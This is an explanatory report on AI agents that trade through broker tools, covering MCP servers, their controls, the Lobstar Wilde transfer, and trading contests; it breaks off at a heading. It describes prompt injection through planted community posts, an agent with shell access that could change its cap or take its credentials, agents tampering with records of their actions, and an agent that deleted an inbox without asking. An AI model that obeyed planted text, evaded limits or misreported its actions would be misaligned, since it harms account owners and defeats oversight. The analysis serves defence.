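# AI agents with access to trading tools: the risks and the controls

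## How an AI agent places an order and where it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads information, decides what to do, acts through software tools, and reads the result before deciding again. If it has an order tool, meaning one that can place, change or cancel orders in a brokerage account, it can trade with its owner's money. Investment firms have traded by computer for decades, and private customers who could program were able to do the same on a small scale. In 2026 retail brokers began to offer ready-made connections that let a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude act in a live account on instructions in ordinary English.

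Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. The agent connects through an MCP server, a program that lists the broker's functions and carries out the agent's calls to them. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, found that 7 of the 14 brokers StockBrokers.com tests have built their own MCP servers. All seven servers launched in 2026, from TradeStation's in January to tastytrade's in September. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, which also covers brokers and platforms outside the United States, reports that almost no packaged products of this kind existed in mid-2025 and names ten by June 2026.

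### One instruction, step by step

Suppose a customer bought shares at $100. They rose to $120 and have since fallen to $116, and she types "buy more if the price falls 5%". The agent could buy at $95, $110.20 or $114, depending on whether it measures the fall from her purchase price, the current price or the peak. She also hasn't said how much to buy or how often. A human broker would ask. An agent may ask too, or it may decide without telling her. One sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is more specific: buy $100 of a share every time it drops 2% or more in a day. But it is still unclear whether the agent should buy once or at every check if the share stays down all afternoon. An agent that checks every ten minutes for three hours and keeps no record of its purchases could spend $1,800.

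A chat assistant does not check prices between messages, so a scheduled job or a program that stays on also has to start each check. If that job or program stops, the agent misses the fall in price.

Next the agent gathers information. The application running the model (the client) asks the MCP server for its list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model picks one, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result for the model to read. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for checking share prices, current holdings, and the account's value and buying power. The results can be old or incomplete. Through Webull's hosted server, for example, an agent gets the same real-time or delayed prices that the customer sees in the Webull app. It sees only the accounts she has authorised, so it may mistake part of her holdings for all of them.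 Prices also stay in the conversation after the agent fetches them, and the model may reuse one that is out of date.

A model can reason badly even when its facts are correct. Inskip asked Claude to design a trade based on the expectation that USO, a fund that follows the oil price, would rise from $127.66 to $140 within two weeks. Claude proposed a pair of options that gains value as the price rises, up to a ceiling. The pair cost about $2.80 a share with either of two expiry dates, and Claude chose the later date, partly because it offered an extra week for no extra money. But the earlier date was better for a customer who expected a quick rise. Inskip estimated that if the fund reached $140 on 13 August, the earlier pair would be worth about $8.30 and the later one about $6.30. Claude's other reason, that the later options had more open contracts and would be easier to trade, was sound,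 which made the error harder to spot.

Before buying, an agent may look up why the price fell, which can involve reading text written by strangers. Webull's hosted server offers news and posts from Webull's user community alongside the tools that prepare orders. Someone could write a post that tells any AI agent to put its remaining cash into a thinly traded share. This is called prompt injection, where someone plants text in material that an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. It can work because language models follow instructions in the content they read and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard.

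The project also cites the programmer Simon Willison's warning that three capabilities together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending information out. Webull's listed tools provide all three, since they can read account positions and community posts and publish a post under the customer's name. An attacker can profit from an order tool without a means of sending information out. If he already owns the thinly traded share, the agents' purchases push up its price and he sells to them.

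Once the agent decides to buy, it can place a market order or a limit order. A market order buys immediately at the best available price. A limit order sets the highest price the buyer will pay, and waits if nobody will sell at that price or lower. A trade that completes all or part of an order is called a fill. The customer didn't specify an order type, so the model has to choose. When the price moves fast, a market order can fill far from the quote the agent read, while a limit order may never fill.

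The client now sends the order to the MCP server, which passes it to the broker. The order may reach the market even though the broker's reply gets lost and the server reports a failure. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on these calls, recommends that clients show such errors to the model so it can correct itself and retry. Retrying makes sense when the error is a mistyped date, but after a lost reply it buys the shares twice. The standard has a label for tools that are safe to repeat and assumes that unlabelled tools are not, but clients vary in how strictly they follow that assumption. The design in tastytrade's *MCP Server* gives more protection. Each order needs a single-use token from a preview of that exact order, so an identical second call should fail, but the agent can still run another preview and get another token.

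The broker then checks whether the account can pay for the order and is allowed to trade the product. Some accounts can pay partly with margin, which is money the broker lends against the customer's holdings. This gives her leverage, meaning a position larger than the money she puts up. If she buys shares with $1,000 of her own money and $1,000 of margin, a 5% fall in their price loses her $100, or 10% of her own money. An agent told to buy whenever the price falls will keep adding to a losing position until the account has nothing left to spend or borrow, or until the broker sells the holdings to recover its loan.

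In a short sale, a trader sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. An agent using stale data can do this by accident. If it still counts 100 shares when only 60 remain, it may sell all 100, and in an account that permits short selling, the other 40 can become a short position. The potential loss on that position is unlimited because the share price has no upper limit.

An order that passed every check may still break a rule at the exchange. If the agent left an old offer to sell at $110 and now bids $110 for the same shares, the account may buy from itself. This self-match changes nobody's holdings but still shows up as trading activity, and regulators treat deliberate self-matching as market manipulation. The agent could not have learned of the rule from the customer's instruction.

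### What separates an order from advice

If the same model had only advised the customer, each of these mistakes would have produced a poor recommendation that she could have ignored. An order can't be undone once it is filled. tastytrade warns that, on its server's default setting, "every order moves real money, immediately and irreversibly". The customer can sell the shares, but only in a new trade at a new price.

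An agent's speed makes a misunderstood instruction more harmful. A person usually places one wrong order and then looks at the account, but an agent can act on the same misunderstanding at every turn of its loop. Robinhood cautions that strategies run by agents may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. Losses can also exceed the sum in the instruction if the agent trades on margin or sells short, and tastytrade tells customers that they may lose more than their initial investment.

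Trading agents also give outsiders more direct influence over a customer's trades. If an agent buys because of a rumour, the customer may never see the text that prompted the purchase, and the writer of that text may have had a strong motive to cause it. A client who hears a rumour from an adviser can at least discount it.

### Agents and fixed-rule programs

Computers traded fast and without supervision long before language models, so the risk an agent adds should be judged against that of an ordinary trading program. A programmer could turn the customer's request into a few lines of code: take yesterday's closing price as the reference, check the current price each minute, and once it is at or below 95% of the reference, buy $500 of shares and stop. To write those lines, the programmer has to decide every point that the English sentence left open. The programmer can then test the program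 on a year of old prices, an invented crash or a missing quote, and it will respond the same way whenever it gets the same input. Programs of this kind have also caused large losses, typically when they met a condition that nobody had tested, but an engineer can test the response to any condition that someone thinks of.

An agent largely removes that assurance. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so identical words and prices can lead to different orders. The AI company may also replace the model. And because the input includes news, posts and conversation, no tester can list every case. Ruppert is an executive at FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. His *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents as systems that plan and act without predefined rules, and notes that they may lack the predictability that traditional supervision assumes.

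Tests on historical prices are also weaker evidence for an agent, since the model may have learned in training how the period ended. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 research systems whose trades had been tested on past data, in simulations or in live markets. Researchers reported splitting the data chronologically for only 50 of them, and reported explicit transaction costs for only 47. If a test lacks either one, a good result is weak evidence of what the system would earn.

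The customer in this example may not need an agent to watch the price. If she uses a limit order at $110.20 that stays open until she cancels it, the broker's system watches the price instead. The agent only has to submit that one order, and she can read it first.

### Where the controls act

Tool removal withholds the order tools from the agent, so it can read data but cannot trade through that connection. The version of Webull's server that customers run on their own computers has a setting that leaves only account and market data switched on. tastytrade's read-only setting hides 14 of the server's 84 tools and rejects any call to them, so an agent that has learned a hidden tool's name elsewhere still cannot use it. Neither setting stops an agent that can trade another way, for instance through a web browser already logged in to the broker.

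Other controls let the agent trade within limits. An agent account is funded separately and is the only account the agent may trade in. Robinhood requires one but makes approval of individual orders optional. Losses cannot exceed the money in that account unless the agent can borrow or sell short there.

A pre-trade limit is a check on an order's size, price or risk, made by code outside the model before the order reaches the market. By default, Webull's local server caps each order at $10,000 and 1,000 shares. It can also restrict trading to a list of symbols, but by default it allows all of them. tastytrade's default cap is $50,000, measured by the order's effect on buying power. Limits on single orders don't stop an agent from placing many orders. Twenty orders of $9,900 would each pass Webull's dollar cap and together come to $198,000, if the account could pay for them. Preventing this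 requires a daily or total spending limit.

An approval step requires a person to confirm an order before it goes out, and its reliability depends on which program asks for the confirmation. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Inskip shows that Claude Desktop lets the user set each action to always run, ask first or never run, so the user can turn the question off. The server of the crypto exchange Kraken asks for approval of every order, except when the client cannot display the question. Webull's hosted server does not rely on the client, because the customer confirms the prepared instruction in Webull's own app. An unattended agent can pass tastytrade's token check, which is easily mistaken for an approval step, because the same agent requests the preview and uses the token.

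Monitoring begins after the agent places an order. tastytrade tags agents' orders so customers can find them in the account history, and Webull's local server keeps an audit log only if the customer turns it on. A kill switch immediately stops an agent from placing more orders, but it does not reverse completed trades, and orders already at the exchange may remain open unless they are cancelled too. Inskip reports tastytrade's warning that cancelling all open orders may cancel a protective stop, which sells a holding if its price drops to a set level.

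### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

The customer could try to get the same protection by telling the agent in her instructions never to spend more than $500 a day. This makes a breach less likely, but the model receives the instruction as text, together with prices, posts and the rest of the conversation. To obey it, the model must apply it at the right moment, add up the day's purchases correctly, and give it priority over a planted line that claims the limit has risen to $5,000. A limit in code, which a post can't change, adds the $120 order to the $450 already spent and rejects it because the total of $570 is over $500.

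In the Model Context Protocol, servers label their own tools, and a server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The project therefore advises developers to treat labels as hints and to rely on deterministic controls for safety guarantees, meaning code that always gives the same output for the same input.

Code can enforce only rules that someone has defined. Inskip's oil trade was based on faulty reasoning, but it was small, in a permitted product and within the account's means, so a size limit would not have stopped it. An instruction such as "nothing too speculative" also has no obvious test in code, so it probably has to stay in the prompt or be applied by a person who reviews each order.

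Customers run tastytrade's server on their own computers and typically put its credentials in the AI client's configuration file. An agent that can also run commands on that computer might change the cap, or take the credentials and send orders straight to the broker, bypassing the server's checks. Running the server on a separate machine, with credentials the agent cannot read, would prevent this.

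## Lobstar Wilde, the agent that sent away its whole token balance

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency token and instead sent him its entire balance of that token. Press reports valued the gift at between $250,000 and $442,000. No control outside the model stopped the transfer.

Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, built the agent as an experiment. He later explained the failure on his blog in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a computer and takes its owner's instructions through chat apps. OpenClaw was then only about three months old. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, traces it to a weekend project that Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started in November 2025.

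### A restart and a gift

For some weeks Pash gave the agent no access to money. On 20 February he gave it an X account, tools for trading tokens, and a wallet holding $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he told it to reach $1 million and make no mistakes. It also reports that he advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motivations and avoid telling it what not to do.

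Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a memecoin named after the agent, and put about 5% of the supply in its wallet. (A memecoin is a token with no business behind it, whose price depends on attention.) When someone begged for money in the agent's replies on X, it would buy a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and post something mocking about it.

On Sunday 22 February, Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. Its conversation contained a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected the conversation each time OpenClaw submitted it. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read the old conversations and catch up, and within minutes it was behaving as before.

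A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance, which was about 52 million tokens. Nearly all of them had been a gift from strangers, but the agent mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it.

A rough price check would have exposed the mistake. If $300 had bought 52.4 million tokens, each would have cost about $0.000006. The reported values of the gift imply a market price about 800 to 1,500 times higher.

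### What the restart erased

Pash describes three layers of memory in OpenClaw. The first is the conversation itself, including tool calls and their results, which the model receives each time it responds. The second is a set of text files that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, containing the agent's personality, its notes and guidance on its tools. The third is a search index that lets the agent look up notes in those files by meaning, but it can't find a fact that isn't written in them.

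The new session kept the files and the index but began with an empty conversation. According to Pash, the agent had never written down that it owned 52 million tokens. It had learned this by checking the wallet, and the result was only in the old conversation.

OpenClaw does have a routine for saving such facts. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Shortly before compaction, OpenClaw can run a "memory flush", a hidden turn that prompts the model to write anything important to disk.

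The flush runs when the conversation reaches a certain length. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, which describes a later version than Pash's, lists a default reserve of 20,000 tokens in the context window (here a token is a fragment of text, not a coin). With a window of 200,000, compaction starts once the conversation passes 180,000 tokens, and the flush comes 4,000 tokens earlier, at 176,000. Pash's session failed because of a malformed message, so its length never triggered the flush. He tried to start compaction by hand, but compaction also needs the model to read the conversation, and the provider rejected that request too. His remaining option was the command for a new session, which doesn't compact the old one.

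A flush might not have helped much anyway, because it relies on the model to choose what to save, and Pash thinks the balance did not seem worth writing down. The summary can also lose information. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a case in which compaction dropped the safety rules from an agent's instructions, and the agent deleted its user's entire inbox without asking.

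Pash writes that the knowledge of the balance existed only in the session that had ended. However, OpenClaw also saves conversations and tool calls in transcript files on disk, and these may have included an earlier balance check. The agent read its old transcripts after the restart but recovered only its habit of buying and giving. The old balance would have been unreliable anyway, because the next trade would have made it out of date. The agent could have checked the wallet's current balance before it bought anything.

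The agent's conversation can also be emptied without a crash. The later version of OpenClaw, by default, starts a new session when the first message arrives after 4 a.m. each day. An agent that trades overnight would need a way to recover its account's state every morning.

### Was it a misplaced decimal point?

Some of the press gave a different explanation. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, wrote that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000, a thousand times as many. Software that stores token amounts as whole numbers and adds the decimal point later can make this kind of error.

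The prices are consistent with the agent having intended to send 52,439 tokens. If the tokens it actually sent were worth $250,000, each was worth about $0.0048, and 52,439 would have been worth $250. At the higher valuation of $441,788, each was worth about $0.0084, and 52,439 would have been worth $442. The user had asked for about $320, which lies between the two.

But a decimal error does not explain why the transfer emptied the wallet. If the agent had worked out how many tokens were worth $320 and then multiplied by a thousand, it would have tried to send 38 million tokens at a price of $0.0084, keeping more than 14 million, or 67 million at $0.0048, which was more than it had. The result would have matched the full balance only if the price was almost exactly $0.0061. Under Pash's explanation, the agent mistook its whole balance for its purchase, so it would have sent the whole balance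 at any price. The figure of 52,439 may just be the amount sent with three digits removed.

The agent gave a third version in a post quoted by Godbole (2026) in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, where it said it had tried to send "four dollars". That amount matches neither the request for 4 SOL nor the $300 purchase, and the agent may have misread the currency when it wrote the post. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, argue that an agent's own account is not enough evidence to settle an insurance claim, partly because agents have tampered with records of their actions.

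Pash's account is better evidence, because he could inspect the agent's files and he describes a failure that fits how OpenClaw works. But he also stood to gain from the story, because each LOBSTAR trade paid a fee into the agent's wallet and the attention brought more trades. Godbole reports that some users on X suspected a publicity stunt, and one pointed out that the recipient had moved his proceeds to a wallet already holding $50,000. That doesn't show that the recipient and Pash knew each other. Pash first suspected prompt injection, but the begging message contained no instruction to empty the wallet, and he concluded that nobody had attacked the agent.

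### What the tokens were worth

The price of LOBSTAR moved so quickly that reports disagree about what the tokens were worth even at the moment of transfer. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* puts the value at $250,000, later rising above $420,000. HodlFM gives $441,788 at the time of the transfer, which it dates to 4:32 p.m. UTC on the Sunday. The higher value fits Godbole's figures better. He reported on Monday morning that the price had risen 32% in 24 hours to $0.01099, so it was about $0.0083 a day earlier. At that price, 52.4 million tokens were worth about $437,000, though the price could have dipped between then and the transfer.

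All of these are paper values, found by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest price. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000, according to SolanaFloor. That is 16% of the lower valuation and 9% of the higher one. Few buyers would pay the quoted price for so many tokens at once, and his own sales pushed the price down.

Pash's headline loss of $450,000 is therefore much more than he could have raised by selling that afternoon. Selling more slowly might have raised more than the recipient got, though a memecoin can also collapse while its owner waits. Of the original $50,000, the agent gave away only the $300 or so it had just spent. Pash reports that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, after the publicity brought in more trading fees.

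He could not get the tokens back. Solana has no bank or broker that can recall a completed transfer, so only the recipient could have returned them. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), classifies the case as realised harm partly for this reason.

### The missing subtraction and the missing cap

The agent needed to read its balance twice. The amount to send was the balance after the purchase minus the balance before it. Suppose the wallet held 52,439,000 tokens afterwards and $300 had bought 35,600 of them, which is what it would buy at $0.0084. The calculation is then:

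52,439,000 − 52,403,400 = 35,600 tokens

If the purchase had failed, the two balances would have been equal and the agent would have sent nothing. The subtraction can still go wrong if somebody else sends LOBSTAR to the wallet between the two readings, as strangers had already done. Taking the token count from the purchase record is safer. In either case, ordinary code can do the arithmetic and pass the result to the transfer tool, so the model never has to supply the number.

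A $500 cap on transfers, enforced outside the model, would have allowed the intended $300 gift and blocked the transfer the agent actually sent. The cap would have worked at any of the reported prices. Even at the average price the recipient got, less than a tenth of a cent per token, the 52.4 million tokens were worth $40,000, or 80 times the cap.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* finds that the software has no fine-grained way to separate permissions between tools, so Pash would probably have had to put the cap in the wallet or in a program between the wallet and the agent. The cap would also need a reliable price feed. If the feed failed and returned zero, a badly written check would value the entire balance at zero and allow the transfer. A second cap set in tokens, perhaps 150,000 per transfer, would not depend on a price.

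The cap would not have corrected the agent's belief about what it had bought. If the cap had blocked the transfer, the agent might have sent the same tokens in smaller amounts, unless there was also a cap on the daily total. The section on spending and order limits explains how firms build and enforce these caps.

Hua and colleagues use a payment cap to compensate users after a loss. The company that provides an agent promises that the agent will make no payment above a set amount, and deposits money to back the promise. If the agent exceeds the cap, a verifier can confirm this from the recorded tool calls, and the user receives a fixed payout. The verifier doesn't have to decide whether the agent misread a balance or misplaced a decimal point. But Pash had built and run the agent himself, so there was no provider to compensate him.

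### From a transfer to a trade

Lobstar Wilde made its error in a transfer. Its earlier trade, a $300 purchase, apparently went as intended. The agent received nothing for the tokens it sent. If it had mistakenly sold all its LOBSTAR at the market price instead, it might have got about $40,000, as the recipient did. A customer can avoid this kind of loss by not giving a trading agent any tool for sending assets out of the account.

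An agent trading in a brokerage account can also mistake the whole balance for its own purchase. Suppose a customer has held 500 shares for years, and tells her agent to buy 10 more and sell those 10 if the price rises by 3%. The agent buys them, and its session restarts overnight. In the morning it reads a holding of 510 shares, assumes it bought them all, and sells all 510 when the price rises. The account owns the shares, so the broker has no reason to refuse the order. At $15 a share, the sale comes to $7,650, which is also within the default limits of Webull's local server.

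She gets the $7,650, but she has sold an investment she meant to keep. She may owe tax on the gain, and buying the shares back will cost more if the price has risen again.

The agent, or the program around it, can avoid this mistake by checking the broker's records after every restart. The current holdings show 510 shares but not which ones the agent bought, so it also needs the list of completed orders, which shows a purchase of 10, and the list of open orders, which shows whether an earlier session has already placed the sale. The program can keep the order tools switched off until it has read all three, and then refuse to sell more than 10 shares under that instruction.

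## Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models traded real money

Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens because it was wrong about its own balance. Language models also lose money on intended trades. The best-known demonstration is Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025. Six models each traded $10,000 of real money for 17 days without human help. Four lost money, and the worst lost more than 60%.

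Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design. The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting with leverage that a coin's price will rise (a long position) or fall (a short position). They could choose among six coins, including bitcoin, on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Every two to three minutes, each model received the same instructions and the same kind of market data (prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them), but no news. To open a position, it had to choose a size and a level of leverage, state its confidence, and set an exit plan with a profit target and a stop-loss.

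The models had no record of their past decisions. But each prompt listed the account's open positions and their exit plans, so a model could not lose track of its holdings as Lobstar Wilde did.

The returns below come from *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain*. Nof1 observed the habits, mostly in trial runs before the contest.

| Model | Final return | Habits |
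|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | Largest positions, highest stated confidence, exit prices closest to the entry price |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +4.9% | Exit prices far from the entry price |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | Rarely went short, held one or two positions at a time |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | Fewest trades, longest holding times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | Most trades, often closed positions before its plan said to |
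| GPT-5 | −62.7% | Lowest stated confidence, often went short |

On these figures, the six accounts together fell from $60,000 to about $43,200, a loss of 28%. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* gives matching results for Qwen and GPT-5. The figures for the models ranked between those two are less certain. The crypto news site ForkLog puts Claude's final balance at $5,799, which would be a loss of 42%, and places Gemini fourth.

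### How the models lost

Nof1's account does not break down the final losses by cause because it was published before the contest ended, but its trial runs show how the losses arose. In the early runs, the models traded too often and took small, quick gains that fees erased, and trading costs dominated the overall result. Nof1 responded by changing the prompt to require exit plans, encourage fewer but larger positions, introduce leverage, and tie position size to the model's stated confidence.

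That last change is questionable, because Nof1 also found that stated confidence seemed unrelated to trading performance. A model that always reports high confidence will bet more. Qwen did this and won, but it would have lost heavily if prices had moved the other way. Trading less did not guarantee a profit either, since Grok 4 typically made the fewest trades and still lost 45%.

Agents can also choose a position size that doesn't suit the market. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,400 closed positions on Hyperliquid, most of them in simulated money at live prices. It sorted the positions into six groups by how much the price had been swinging before each trade, and the median leverage was five times in every group. A careful trader would borrow less when prices swing more, because at five times leverage a 20% move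 against a position can wipe out all the money put up for it. The exchange usually liquidates, or forcibly closes, such a position before that point. In the group with the smallest price swings, 0.7% of positions were liquidated, compared with 4.3% in the group with the largest.

One of Claude's trades in Alpha Arena shows how leverage and fees combine. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude bought contracts on 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, using 20 times leverage. The position was worth $66,976, and Claude had to put up a twentieth of that, or $3,349. It set the stop-loss at $106,361, which is 1.5% below the purchase price. Nof1 does not state the fee, so assume 0.055% of the position's value each way, the rate at which Barton and colleagues compared results on the same exchange. If the price had fallen to the stop, Claude would have lost:

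- Fall in price: 0.62 × ($108,026 − $106,361) = $1,032
- Fee to open: $66,976 × 0.00055 = $37
- Fee to close: $65,944 × 0.00055 = $36
- Total: $1,105

A fall of 1.5% would therefore have cost 10.8% of the account and a third of the money put up for the trade. Five such losses in a row, with each position the same size relative to the account, would cost 43% of the account. The stop may also fill at a worse price than the one set if the market is falling fast.

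The fees apply to the whole $66,976, not just the $3,349. Opening and closing the position at an unchanged price would cost $74, or 0.7% of the account. A model that did this 50 times, about three times a day during the contest, would lose 30% of its money even if the price never moved.

Some errors came from misreading correct data. Nof1's early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and included a note explaining this, but several models read them in the opposite order, so a rising price would have looked like a falling one. Models also behaved inconsistently when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. Nof1 fixed both problems by rewriting the prompt, but a customer who writes her own instructions might not know to do this.

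The models also had trouble with their own plans. A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.7 and planned to take a 0.5% profit, but wrote the target price as 4,477.47, only 0.3% above the purchase price. It later noticed the mismatch, hesitated, and held on instead of taking the profit. GPT-5 was unsure how to apply a phrase from its own exit plan. In another test, Nof1 temporarily barred a Gemini model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model changed its plan in name only, then went back to holding.

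### What one run per model can show

Alpha Arena showed that a leading model with leverage and no outside limit on its losses can lose most of an account in 17 days. One such loss is enough to establish that, but the contest is much weaker evidence about which model trades best.

Bitcoin reached Claude's target price of $111,000 the next day, and the trade made about $1,840 before fees. Shortly before that, Claude's account was up 23%, slightly more than Qwen's eventual winning return. Claude might have been reported as a skilled trader if the contest had lasted two days, but by the end it had lost over 40% of that balance.

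Luck can also produce a winner among models with no skill. Suppose each of six models trades at random and has a one in four chance of finishing at least 20% up, which is plausible with high leverage. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one finishes that far up is 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%. In the actual contest the results weren't independent, because all six models traded the same coins over the same two weeks. A model that preferred short positions would have done better in a falling market without being any better at predicting the market.

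Repeated runs give some idea of how much chance affects results. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested agents on historical US share prices and ran some models twice, changing only the random seed. The two runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 part of the test were only 8.7 points apart. These agents could only buy shares and made decisions about once a week, so the gap between runs of the same model would probably have been wider in Alpha Arena, where leverage magnified the gains and losses on every trade.

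Nof1 acknowledged most of this. It warned that early success might be luck, said that rankings had varied between its own runs, and did not claim to have found a permanent best model.

### Later contests and newer models

Nof1's next contest, in late 2025, moved to US technology shares. Eight models traded for two weeks in four separate competitions, one of which allowed high leverage. Together they lost about a third of their capital, with a profit in only 6 of the 32 results, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The models still differed widely in how often they traded. Under the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

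Grok 4.20 won with an average return of 12% and made a profit in all four competitions, according to ForkLog. This consistency suggests skill more strongly than a single win would, although all four competitions took place in the same two weeks.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. The test ran for 57 days from January 2026. It again included a version of Grok 4.20, along with models newer than those in Alpha Arena, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It was also more tightly controlled than Alpha Arena. The models saw the same set of markets, code outside the models prevented leverage, and no model could put more than 15% of its account into one market.

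All six models lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% in early February but finished down 20.0%. The cap applied to each market separately, and the models made between 129 and 886 trades each. Trading costs matter even without leverage, because the gap between the buying and selling price was often 2 to 5 cents. A model that bought at 50 cents and could sell only at 48 immediately lost 4%.

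The same models lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks on Polymarket, a rival exchange where they could search for their own markets. They may have picked better bets, or the prices there may have been more favourable; Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two. One of the six models made no trades there, which reduced the average loss.

So newer models did not turn the losses into profits. The worst loss was about half as large as GPT-5's in Alpha Arena, but the rules had also changed, and the ban on leverage may explain the improvement. Each model again had only one run on each exchange.

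Tests on past data allow more runs, and their results match the live ones. Wang made 91 runs with six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. He looked for alpha, the return left after subtracting what a portfolio earned from the market as a whole and from broad styles such as growth shares. No run had a statistically significant alpha. The agents' individual trades did no better than trades in randomly chosen shares from the same industry.

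Any memory of the test period should have helped the agents. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how particular shares had moved in 2022, it got the direction right 75% of the time. The agents showed no measurable skill even with that possible advantage in the older periods.

The strongest recent models have not clearly changed this. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models write trading strategies for Chinese shares using data from 2022 and 2023, then tested them on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held every share in equal amounts. Barton and colleagues gave three leading models 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although the most expensive model cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest.

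These tests mostly gave the models little beyond public data. An agent might do better with private research or a strategy supplied by a skilled trader. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that models need a sophisticated supporting system "to even give them a chance". Nof1's business is a system for retail traders who want to build such agents, so he has an interest in that conclusion too. In May 2026 Nof1 was still preparing a second season with web search and more data.

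### Users who want more risk

In the contests the models chose their own risks, but a customer can also push an agent into risks it would have avoided. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude how he traded, then let it manage $100,000 of simulated money. The agent kept choosing large, established companies, but Nesler wanted bigger moves and repeatedly overrode it.

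After Nesler tuned it, the agent returned about 7% over 30 days, compared with about 4.5% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. During that time, its portfolio fell by as much as 22% from a peak. Nesler says anybody could get such a return "with dumb luck on options", and he doesn't recommend giving the agent real cash.

He did let it bet about $30 on Kalshi. It bet badly on sports but won about 60% of its trades on the price of bitcoin, and eventually lost everything. A trader can win most bets and still lose money if the contracts cost too much. At 70 cents each, ten contracts cost $7, and six winners at $1 each pay back only $6.

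Barton and colleagues measured how users' choices affected a fleet of trading agents. Users set their agents' risk tolerance and trading frequency on scales from 1 to 5, and higher risk settings led to higher leverage. Agents that followed price trends at the highest frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Trend-following agents at lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

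Asking the agent to consider the danger did not help. Some agents calculated how far the price could move before liquidation and wrote it down before trading, but they chose the same position sizes. Their positions were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the other agents. A direct rule about amounts can work better. Wang added an instruction to hold 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or worse, and GPT-5.6 Luna reduced its share holdings by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons.

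Individual success stories are harder to evaluate. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times quotes Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor and content creator who says his agent helped turn $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months. Another trader, Colin Edsman, says his agents are beating most of the accounts he manages himself. Both claims are self-reported and may be true, but people who lost money are less likely to post about it or talk to a journalist. Some success stories are false, such as a post with 4.7 million views that claimed a 5,860% return in two days on Polymarket.

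Counting every account reduces the problem of selective reporting. In February and March 2026, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 agent accounts that traded memecoins in an earlier system studied by Barton and colleagues. The median account kept about half its value, and only 16.2% of accounts ended in profit. More than 500 owners could still truthfully report that their agent had made them money.

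## TradeTrap, a test of agents fed false information

The models in Alpha Arena lost money on correct data, and Lobstar Wilde misread its own balance without anyone attacking it. An outsider who can falsify what an agent reads can cause such errors on purpose. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage in a test on historical share prices. Fake news cut one agent's return from 11.59% to 5.26%. Another agent went from a gain of 0.91% to a loss of 61.02% when it was given false data about its own holdings.

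### The agents and the market

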